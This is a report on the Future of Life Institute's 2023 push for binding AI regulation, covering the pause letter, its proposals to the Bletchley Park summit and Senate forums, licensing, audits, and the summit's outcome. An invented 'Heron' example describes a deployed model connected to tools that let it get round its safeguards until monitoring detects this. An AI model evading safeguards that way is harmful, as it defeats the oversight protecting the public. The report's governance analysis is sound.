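# The Future of Life Institute at the Bletchley Park Summit and the Senate AI Insight Forum, 2023

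## The institute, the summit and the Senate forums

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially from advanced artificial intelligence. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems. The companies carried on, and that autumn FLI took its case to two governments. It sent the British government proposals for the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November. On 24 October FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, took part in one of the closed "AI Insight Forums" that Senator Chuck Schumer was running in Washington.

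### FLI before 2023

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Tegmark, a professor at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. In the autumn of 2023 Tegmark was president, Aguirre executive director and Mark Brakel director of policy. FLI's *Our people* page now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, and Tegmark as founder and chair.

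Elon Musk was an early donor, giving $10 million for a research programme on keeping AI beneficial, as Galef (2015) announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave much more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page, part of his gift is an endowment, and Buterin has no role in decisions. FLI now refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Musk's.

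FLI's main earlier work on AI governance, the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), came out of a conference it held at Asilomar, California, that January. The principles are 23 short statements on research, ethics and the longer term, and 5,720 people have signed them. Many are general, such as those on privacy and shared prosperity. A few cover matters that were in dispute in 2023. Signatories agreed that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, that nobody should assume a firm limit on what future systems can do, and that systems able to improve or copy themselves need strict controls. They also agreed that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all cognitive tasks, should serve all humanity and not one state or organisation. No regulator enforced the principles, so a company could sign them, or have its researchers sign, and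 still build whatever it liked.

### The pause letter

By 2023 FLI had concluded that developers were ignoring the principles. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, was dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The letter quotes the Asilomar text on planning for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". FLI complained that no such planning was happening and that laboratories were instead racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control.

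FLI asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing products.

The six months were for writing shared safety rules. Independent outside experts would audit developers' compliance by examining their AI systems or how they built them. FLI wanted any system that followed the rules to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". It also wanted developers to help policymakers create new regulators, a certification system, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and public funding for safety research. It called for tracking leaked models and large concentrations of compute, the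 computing power (mostly specialised chips in data centres) that developers use to train and run models. Anyone who has a leaked model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make it up, can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Nine days later, FLI gave a partial definition in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). FLI wrote that most researchers regard the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, which it did not name. Such a threshold would be useful in practice because a regulator can count chips and hours before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But computation is an imperfect proxy, because better training methods can produce a stronger model from the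 same amount.

FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Both researchers signed it, as did Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. FLI counted 27,565 by 5 May and over 30,000 by September. The early list was unreliable. The letter spread on social media before its planned release, and some people found that others had added their names without permission. FLI said it had since checked the names at the top of the list.

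Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell were among the letter's critics. Their paper on the dangers of large language models is the first source cited in its footnotes, but they objected that FLI was drawing attention to speculative futures and away from people whom AI was already harming. FLI answered that it took discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power seriously and had supported rules against them. This reply is fair given FLI's record, but it doesn't settle which problem legislators with limited time should take up first.

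Another objection was that foreign rivals would catch up during a pause. FLI replied that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by launching a system they cannot control. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted some gene-splicing experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that researchers have paused before, but it is a weaker precedent for companies under commercial pressure. FLI partly conceded this, saying it believed the leading laboratories would like a pause but might feel unable to stop while competitors kept going. Someone would have to secure a commitment from all of them to remove that pressure.

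In its newsletter *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledged that a pause "never materialized" and judged that the race between companies had intensified. It still credited the letter with starting a wider conversation about existential risk. If competition kept the companies from pausing, the letter's fallback proposal, government action, had been the more serious one all along. FLI now pressed for hard law, meaning binding and enforceable legal rules, rather than declarations and voluntary commitments.

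### Why Britain called a summit

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023 during a visit to Washington. He gave safety as the reason, but he plainly had national ambitions too. According to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), he hoped to create a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Days later, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), he was due to tell technology leaders that he wanted the country to be the intellectual and geographical home of AI regulation. The venue, Bletchley Park in Buckinghamshire, had housed Britain's Enigma codebreakers and has a place in the history of computing.

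The UK government's case for urgency was close to FLI's. Its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) introduction said that models many times more powerful might soon appear, that even their builders sometimes could not predict what they would do, and that such models could by default reach people who meant harm. It defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Under this definition, a model can fall behind the frontier as newer ones improve, whereas FLI had drawn its line at one particular model.

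Officials chose to concentrate on misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and on loss of control over advanced systems that people would want aligned with their values and intentions. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation mainly to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy, but said it did not mean to play them down.

On 4 September the UK government published five objectives for the meeting:

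- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need for action
- a process for continuing international collaboration, including support for national and international frameworks
- appropriate measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer
- areas for joint research, such as the evaluation of what models can do
- a demonstration of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world

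None of the five mentions binding law. The third comes nearest to regulation, but it covers what organisations should do without specifying who would make them do it. Elsewhere in the introduction, officials welcomed work on voluntary measures as an interim step while understanding of the technology improved. FLI was therefore asking for legislation at a meeting whose hosts had planned for something less binding.

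The government limited the event to around 100 participants. It wanted a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area". Its introduction gave no more precise criterion, so the government had wide discretion over whom to invite. Two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, opened discussions with countries and some frontier AI companies, so from the start the government was consulting companies it might one day regulate. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a round table with civil society groups.

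People who were not among the hundred attendees could contribute beforehand at events the government arranged with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the trade association techUK and others. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's summary of pre-summit engagement, gives a total of 24 events. Participants broadly accepted the focus on frontier risks but also raised deepfakes, job losses and discrimination, which the summit's main agenda largely set aside.

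### How the Senate forums worked

Schumer, a New York Democrat and then Senate majority leader, announced his forums in June 2023. In an ordinary Senate hearing, a few witnesses make statements to a committee and answer senators' questions, usually in public. Schumer thought this too slow for AI. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records that he promised a series of meetings with invited experts instead, and held nine between 13 September and 6 December. His co-hosts were Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

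Each forum had a theme, such as the workforce, elections, copyright or national security. Guests could submit short written statements, then talked for two or three hours in a room closed to the press and the public, with Schumer asking questions. The first forum lasted about six hours, and more than 65 senators attended but could not ask questions. Far fewer attended later sessions. The forums produced no bill, and senators took no votes at them. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told senators that their job was to "listen and learn", after which the committees would lead the way.

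The guest list and the secrecy both drew complaints. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I., but it’s limiting*, described the objection to asking executives how Congress should regulate products they expected to profit from. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent. The balance improved somewhat. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The closed sessions also had some benefit, since guests could speak more freely than at a hearing.

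Tegmark attended only the second forum, held on 24 October, whose theme was innovation. Bengio and Russell attended the session on "doomsday scenarios" six weeks later. Tegmark submitted a written statement and took part in a closed discussion. There was no public hearing, so "testimony" is a loose word for his contribution. The discussion had 21 guests and lasted three hours, which would have allowed each guest less than nine minutes on average even if no senator had spoken. His written statement is much better evidence of what he wanted senators to know than his part in the discussion.

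### March to December 2023

On 25 October, the day after Tegmark's appearance, FLI and the youth advocacy group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for federal licensing of AI, which would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing certain systems. FLI's newsletter *Everyone's (Finally) Talking About AI Safety* lists the letter with two larger events of the same month: an executive order on AI from President Joe Biden, and a voluntary code of conduct for developers from the G7 group of rich democracies. The summit opened at Bletchley two days after both, on 1 November, the same day Schumer hosted his third and fourth forums.

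| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | FLI publishes the pause letter |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the AI Safety Summit |
| 21 June | Schumer announces the AI Insight Forums |
| 4 September | The UK government publishes the summit's five objectives |
| 13 September | Schumer hosts the first forum |
| 22 September | Six months have passed since the letter, with no pause |
| 24 October | Tegmark takes part in the second forum |
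| 25 October | FLI and Encode Justice call for federal licensing |
| 30 October | Biden signs his executive order; the G7 releases its code of conduct |
| 1–2 November | Governments meet at Bletchley Park and issue the Bletchley Declaration; Schumer hosts forums three and four on the first day |
| 8 November | Schumer hosts forums five and six |
| 29 November | Schumer hosts the seventh forum |
| 6 December | Schumer hosts the last two forums, on doomsday scenarios and national security |

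## What FLI asked the summit to do

The Future of Life Institute released its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* on 10 September 2023, six days after the UK government published its five objectives. Tegmark and Aguirre addressed the document to Sunak and Donelan. They asked the summit to do three things, of which only the third went beyond the UK government's plans: establish a common understanding of how severe and urgent the risks were, recognise that some solutions needed a unified global response, and embrace "urgent government intervention, including hard law where appropriate".

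FLI asked the summit for lasting rules rather than a pause, though it mentioned its March letter calling for one. One of the rules would require a licence for large training runs, which would let a government block a run before it began.

### The draft declaration

FLI wrote a declaration for the governments to sign, which started from three premises. The first was that increasingly powerful AI poses potentially catastrophic risks, through accidents, misuse or structural problems. The second was that governments have to lead in reducing those risks, and should regulate advanced AI as they regulate other dangerous technologies. The third was that governments need to coordinate continually, because the systems and their risks cross borders.

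The signatories would make five commitments. They would meet again every six months, spend more public money on safety research, and write national AI safety strategies. They would set up a working group to design a new global agency. They would encourage leading companies to share information with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a British government team that the UK intended to make available to other countries.

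Most of the substance is in the national strategies, for which FLI listed seven measures:

- standards for advanced AI, with benchmarks and thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mandatory audits of potentially dangerous systems by independent third parties before release
- monitoring of anyone with a large concentration of AI compute
- safety protocols to stop people developing, deploying or stealing systems with dangerous capabilities
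- restrictions on open-source AI above certain capability thresholds
- immediate improvements to cybersecurity at leading AI companies
- changes to national liability law to suit AI

FLI put licensing in a separate roadmap for the months after the summit, so a government could have signed the declaration without agreeing to approve training runs.

### Advice to the hosts and the major powers

FLI asked Britain to involve all the major AI powers, naming Brazil, China, the EU, India, Japan and the US. It advised China and the US, in identical words, to keep up an open dialogue despite economic and strategic competition, arguing that threats from advanced AI require cooperation much as climate change does. There was also a practical case for inviting China, because rules for American companies alone would have left in place the fear of being overtaken that had helped to defeat the pause.

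FLI wanted autonomous weapons left off the agenda because a treaty process was already emerging elsewhere, and it thought that covering too many issues could delay progress on civilian AI. That was sensible for a two-day meeting, though it excluded a field in which governments are the customers.

FLI asked that companies wanting to attend submit their safety plans beforehand, and that Britain pass the plans to other governments for scrutiny. Ministers could then have compared the plans before meeting the executives. FLI also asked Britain to introduce its own AI legislation, arguing that no government could manage society-wide risks sector by sector or through voluntary guidelines. This would have required Britain to change its policy, which was to regulate AI according to the context in which people used it.

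FLI's other advice was more routine. It said China should explain its new interim rules on generative AI. The EU should share what it had learned from drafting its AI Act, and be ready to adapt its rules if the summit identified risks they didn't cover. The US should check that companies were keeping their recent voluntary commitments, and fast-track binding law.

### A forecast from 2022

FLI suggested three sessions for the summit. One would cover harms that had already happened, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which governments used simple algorithms against people claiming benefits. This partly answered the complaint that FLI ignored present harms. In the other two, Bengio would speak about misuse and Russell about accidents with systems that people could not control.

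To support the session on accidents, FLI cited a survey of "738 leading AI scientists" who, in aggregate, saw a 50% chance of systems surpassing human abilities in all domains before 2060. The source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). FLI reported the date correctly, since the aggregate forecast was 2059, but it described the respondents loosely, and the word "leading" was its own. AI Impacts had contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial.

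Respondents were asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume no major disruption to science. AI Impacts left out a similar question about the full automation of labour, which had produced much later dates in 2016, and warned that its figure was therefore probably low. FLI mentioned none of this.

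*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the follow-up survey, put the forecast's 50% date at 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's survey had. An estimate that moves so far in a year is weak evidence for any particular date. Other answers from the 2022 survey would have supported FLI's case better. In that survey, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, and the median respondent to another question gave a 10% chance that human failure to control AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power.

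### From chips to release

FLI's roadmap for national governments amounts to a sequence of controls:

1. The government maps large concentrations of AI chips and the supply chains behind them.
2. Developers report large training runs.
3. Developers get a licence for such a run by showing that they comply with the required safety precautions.
4. Before release, the developer's staff and independent auditors test the model for dangerous capabilities, controllability and ethical alignment.
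5. The results determine how the developer may release the model, from publishing it openly to not releasing it at all. If the model fails its audit, the law prohibits release.
6. After release, monitoring continues. New techniques that significantly change what the model can do trigger another assessment, and unacceptably dangerous behaviour triggers immediate withdrawal.

The sequence starts with hardware because the most capable models need data centres with several thousand advanced chips, which are hard to hide. A government that doesn't know where the chips are can't tell whether someone has failed to report a training run. New national agencies would enforce the rules, and private auditors would work under arrangements meant to minimise conflicts of interest. FLI did not say who would choose or pay the auditors.

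For the audits, FLI linked to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* argued for controlling development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally first. But it considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, and expressed concern that applying it to the models of 2023 would overburden developers. FLI omitted that caution when it wrote that governments "must" develop licensing for large training runs.

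An invented example shows how the steps connect. A company plans to train a model called Heron on 20,000 chips in a data centre that the government has already mapped. It reports the run and gets a licence after showing that it can protect the model's weights from theft. Auditors then find that Heron can plan and carry out attacks on power grids, so the model fails and the company is not allowed to release it. The company adds safeguards and applies again, and this time the auditors approve a limited release in which customers use Heron on the company's own servers. Four months later, customers connect Heron to new software tools that let it get round the safeguards. Monitoring detects this, a new assessment confirms it, and the company shuts off access the same day.

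The last step works only because the company still holds the weights. If it had published them, other people would have copies and nobody could withdraw the model.

### Who sets the thresholds

FLI's proposals depend on thresholds that it did not set. It left national governments to write the standards and the global agency to promote agreement on them. It named automated cyberattacks and fraud as capabilities to restrict, but did not specify how good at either a model would have to be to be restricted.

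A regulator could instead count the computation used to train a model. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as an example of a training run large enough to regulate. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, gave 10^24. Both figures were only examples, but they differ by a factor of a hundred, and FLI relied on both papers. Any fixed number also goes out of date as training methods improve, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that a formula lowers over time.

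Capability is closer to what matters, but harder to define. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that putting a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice involves value judgments and is sometimes not technically feasible. How much help with making a pathogen is too much depends partly on how much risk a society will accept, which scientists can't decide for it. Stanford HAI favoured outside audits under government supervision, which would let officials check companies' claims without hiring many experts. It was wary of a new AI super-regulator whose powers overlapped with those of existing agencies. On that view, FLI's proposal for audits was better than its proposal for national agencies.

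*An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, compared AI with medicines, which American companies must test before the government allows their sale. It concluded that a simple version of this system would suit frontier AI badly. Heron illustrates one difference, since a pill does not gain new abilities after approval. The monitoring after release that FLI proposed would help with that only if the tests were good, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust set of tests.

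FLI's sequence at least combines the two kinds of threshold sensibly. Developers must apply for a licence if their training run is large enough, and they may release the resulting model only if it passes the audit. If the compute threshold is too low, developers of harmless models lose time and money but can still release them. Setting it too high is worse, because a dangerous model could be trained without any official knowing.

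### Objections to licensing and to limits on open models

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already argued against licensing that summer, in Normal Tech's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They said that malicious developers would ignore it, and that catching them would take ever more surveillance as training became cheaper. Training an image classifier to a given standard had become 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Training Falcon, then one of the best open language models, had taken 384 chips 60 days, which they priced at under $1 million. The top of the price range they quote would put it nearer $2.3 million, which hardly weakens their point. They concluded that licensing would work for a few years at most, and that it would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that one flaw in a popular model could expose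 thousands of products.

The point about cost is strong against any plan to keep a capability out of circulation forever. It is weaker against FLI's plan, which applied to the largest training runs of the day. A few years' warning of a dangerous capability is worth having if governments use the time to prepare defences. The two halves of the argument also conflict, since a rule too weak to stop anybody wouldn't do much to concentrate the industry. They could both be true if honest small developers obeyed the rule and criminals didn't, and that is a real danger. Anderljung and colleagues listed concentration and regulatory capture among the risks of their own proposal, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers.

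Kapoor and Narayanan suspected regulatory capture partly because AI companies were asking for licences. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called on Congress to create an agency that would license efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities". FLI takes no money from such companies, but a rule can favour them even if its authors did not intend it to.

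Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected most strongly to restrictions on open models, whose weights anyone can download. In a 29 October post quoted by DailyAI, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and said that Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He warned that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control people's "entire digital diet". The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* pointed out that Meta had a commercial interest in open models, but judged LeCun's views to be sincere.

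FLI's proposed restrictions on open models would start at a capability threshold, and full open-sourcing was one of the forms of release it would permit. It wanted a threshold because, once the expensive training is over, ordinary consumer hardware can be enough to adapt a model for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens. The restrictions would also prevent outside researchers from freely examining the strongest models, and small companies would have to rent models from large ones. Whether the restrictions are justified despite these drawbacks depends on what the model adds. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm over what people could do without it. A threshold of that kind would probably have kept most of the open models LeCun was defending in 2023 legal, but FLI did not commit itself to one.

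### A global agency

FLI wanted the working group to have a blueprint for the agency ready by the next summit, which it suggested holding in May 2024, with Britain as temporary secretariat. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards such as capability thresholds, and help with implementation and enforcement. The draft declaration went further and asked for an agency that could "ensure global adherence". FLI cited the International AI Organisation (IAIO), which Trager and colleagues had proposed in August, as an example of how such an agency might work.

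The IAIO would certify countries rather than companies. It would write minimum standards with national regulators. Each country would put the standards into law and police its own developers, and the IAIO would audit whether the country had adequate rules and could enforce them. In one version, countries would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Those data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

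Certified countries would enforce the rules, since the IAIO itself would have no power to punish anyone. They would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how countries oversee air safety, and the US can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. In the strictest version of the plan, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to earn a certificate. Enforcement would then become the default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid it.

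Trager and colleagues left inspection to national regulators because governments would fear that international inspectors would take their companies' secrets. Rival governments must therefore trust each other's regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency monitor data centres remotely using cryptography, and perhaps send in auditors later. That would produce better evidence, but governments would have to give the agency access.

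To support their model, Trager and colleagues noted that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of the fall. The design is weakest when a large country stays out. Losing access to foreign markets would hurt a small exporter badly, but the US or China, with a huge home market and strong developers, might tolerate it. Trager and colleagues conceded that the exit of a few key markets could unravel the strict version, that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation, and that software is harder to control than physical goods. FLI's plan for an agency therefore depended heavily on its advice to invite China.

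Even full membership would leave a gap, because the IAIO would cover only civilian AI. A government could move its riskiest work into a military programme and keep its certificate. Legislators have since made similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national rules, found recurring exemptions for defence and national security across its sample.

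## What the summit agreed and how FLI judged it

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed with FLI that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they left out nearly all the compulsory measures FLI wanted. On 1 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. On 2 November, some of them reached a voluntary agreement with AI companies on testing new models. FLI welcomed the results and continued to call for legislation.

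### Who attended

The UK government's list of attendees includes FLI among 46 academic and civil society organisations but names no individuals. Brakel and Tegmark both attended, and Brakel recorded an episode of FLI's podcast on the second morning. FLI's newsletter for that month, *Save the EU AI Act*, notes that the Guardian, the Washington Post and Axios all quoted Tegmark on the summit.

No public record shows which discussions either man joined. The official summaries of the first day's eight roundtables, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), name only the chairs, none of whom came from FLI. Attending did not guarantee much influence. Perrigo (2023) reported in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* that Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, complained that most of the consequential decisions were opaque to civil society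 groups even when they were in the room.

### The declaration and the other agreements

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories accepted that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. They named misuse and loss of control as sources of risk, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

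The signatories said developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. Each country would write risk-based policies to suit its own circumstances and laws. The signatories also agreed that countries should consider the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

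The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the other results. Bengio would lead an international report on the science of frontier AI. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and Britain launched an AI safety institute, a government body that would test advanced models and research their risks. The US announced its own institute during the summit. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley.

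Participants also raised stronger measures but put them off to later summits. Several thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. One suggestion was that governments should sometimes presume a model dangerous until it was proved safe, which is close to the pre-release audit FLI had proposed. At the roundtable on loss of control, participants said that existing models posed no existential risk but that they could not rule it out for future ones. According to the meeting's notes, they thought it might be suitable to restrict some frontier development further, or even to pause it, which FLI had called for in its letter seven months earlier.

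The table compares FLI's draft declaration with everything governments agreed over the two days.

| FLI's draft | What governments agreed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise potentially catastrophic risks | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Adopted |
| Governments lead, and regulate advanced AI like other dangerous technologies | Each country builds its own risk-based policies, with no promise to regulate | Partly adopted |
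| Recognise that the risks need global coordination | Many risks are international and best addressed through cooperation | Adopted |
| Meet every six months | Two more summits, with no schedule after that | Partly adopted |
| More public money for safety research | Support for a research network and public-sector research, with no sum | Partly adopted |
| National standards, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Evaluation metrics and testing tools, with no thresholds | Partly adopted |
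| Mandatory independent audits before release | Voluntary testing, by some countries and companies | Partly adopted |
| Monitoring of large concentrations of compute | Nothing | Absent |
| Protocols against dangerous development and theft, and better security at companies | Discussion only | Absent |
| Restrictions on open models above a capability threshold | Debate without agreement | Absent |
| Changes to liability law | Nothing | Absent |
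| A working group to design a global agency | Nothing | Absent |
| Companies share information with the British taskforce, which serves other countries too | The taskforce becomes the safety institute, companies agree to work with it, and Britain will share its work widely | Adopted |

The summit accepted FLI's description of the problem and agreed to some voluntary steps, but it adopted none of the measures FLI wanted that would have required new law. Even the agreement on testing was vague. Perrigo pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain early or priority access to their models in June, and that Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added. Sunak also did not comment on whether governments would get the models' weights or only be able to send the models questions.

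A global agency would have been hard to agree on even with more time. Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who attended, recalled that people argued for at least eight different international organisations to take the lead (Margetts, in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*).

The rows marked "adopted" are poor evidence that FLI influenced anyone. The UK government's objectives predated FLI's letter and overlapped with much of it. By 19 October, Britain was circulating a draft that referred to "catastrophic harm", according to Fortune (2023). FLI's proposals were five weeks old by then and could have contributed to the wording, but British officials had their own reasons to use it. The six-month interval is better evidence, because FLI had asked for exactly that and suggested May 2024, when the Seoul summit took place. But a host who thought the technology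 was moving fast might have chosen the same interval without any advice.

### How Brakel and Tegmark judged it

Brakel gave his verdict before the second day's sessions, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*. He called the shared statement on catastrophic risk a milestone and was delighted that the next summit would come in six months. He was also impressed by what a government's involvement could achieve. Two weeks earlier, at a round table at the British embassy in Washington, he had watched British diplomats explain AI safety to American agencies, which a small community of academics could never have done on that scale. But he warned that the summit had not created enforcement agencies or hard law, and left those for the next one.

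Brakel was also pleased that China and the US had shared a platform. He said China had been invited only to the first day until about three days before, when Britain extended the invitation to the second, smaller meeting. He was describing the invitation rather than a meeting he had seen, so his account doesn't establish that China attended. UKTN (2023) confirms that China signed the declaration and took an active part in the summit, but not what it did on the second day. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, described the testing agreement as one between "a western subset" of the governments and American technology companies. If that is right, China was outside the second day's main agreement whether or not its delegates attended.

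In their September letter to Sunak and Donelan, Tegmark and Aguirre had hoped the summit would start a new international architecture for regulating AI, which was more than it achieved. At the end of the first day, Tegmark was cheerful about the quarrel between people worried about existential risk and people worried about present harms, which he said was "starting to melt away", Digitimes reported. He argued that anyone concerned about loss of control would have to support those warning of immediate harms and win them as allies for safety standards. Loss of control remained his main concern, and it was the one global risk he and Aguirre singled out in a 2025 letter to the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

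### The scorecard and the Safety Standards Policy

Two days before the summit, FLI published a more detailed plan, *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023). The scorecard compares 17 proposals on 12 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposal requires third-party audits, makes developers liable for harm or exempts military AI. Anthropic's policy and the British government's guidance to companies each get five ticks, Biden's executive order gets six and FLI's own policy gets 11. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down advanced AI development gets all 12.

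The scorecard is useful for seeing what a proposal leaves out, but its totals mean little. FLI chose the questions, and gave a voluntary policy and a binding law the same credit for not exempting open models. At least one tick looks wrong. FLI credits the International AI Organisation with not exempting military AI, although Trager and colleagues designed it for civilian AI only.

The Safety Standards Policy set the thresholds that FLI had left open in September. It took four "AI Safety Levels" from Anthropic and attached legal duties to them. A system can fall into a level because of either its amount of computation or its capabilities.

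| Level | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No meaningful catastrophic risk, as with a program that only plays chess | No requirement | No requirement |
| 2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as bioweapon instructions too unreliable to be useful | The developer registers with a national authority | Authorities audit the system in every country where people can use it |
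| 3 | 10^26 operations, or a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or low-level autonomy | A national authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve the developer's estimate that the risk of major harm is below a set limit |
| 4 | 10^27 operations, or the potential to enable AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable cognitive tasks | An international agency approves a safety plan | The agency certifies a formal proof that the model meets its safety requirements |

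Developers of any model above level 1 would be liable for harm it contributed to, even if it had been stolen, which would give them a strong reason to guard the weights.

A developer has to register a level 2 system before training it. Because level 2 has no computation threshold, the developer would have to forecast the model's capabilities, which nobody can test until the model exists. Levels 3 and 4 work better because they have computation thresholds.

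Level 4 comes close to a ban. The proof would have to cover controllability, alignment with human values and robustness to malicious use, and nobody in 2023 could prove this about a large language model. Until the international agency existed, the UN Security Council would have to approve level 4 systems, so any of its five permanent members could have vetoed an American company's model. FLI denied that it wanted to pause all AI, and said that companies could go on developing commercially useful systems. But it did advocate an immediate pause on every system that failed its standards, which revived its March call for a pause and added conditions for ending it.

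### The dispute over responsible scaling

Anthropic's version of the levels was part of a responsible scaling policy, a company's own commitment to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of dangerous capability. The British government encouraged such policies, and seven developers published safety policies of varying quality on 27 October. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Meta 48%, with low marks for securing model weights and preventing misuse. A harsher review, *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, found none of the policies close to adequate and criticised the British government for not asking for independent risk assessments.

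FLI objected mainly to who decides whether development is safe enough to continue. Anthropic's policy left that decision to the company, whereas FLI wanted developers to satisfy government-appointed experts. Brakel thought the levels were a helpful commitment and would help officials write rules. But a company's policy cannot make rivals register their models or establish who pays for a disaster. Brakel also thought many companies would welcome enforced rules, since a firm that has to make a profit can't be much more careful than its competitors. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) more bluntly called voluntary commitments an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction, and argued for a global cap on training compute.

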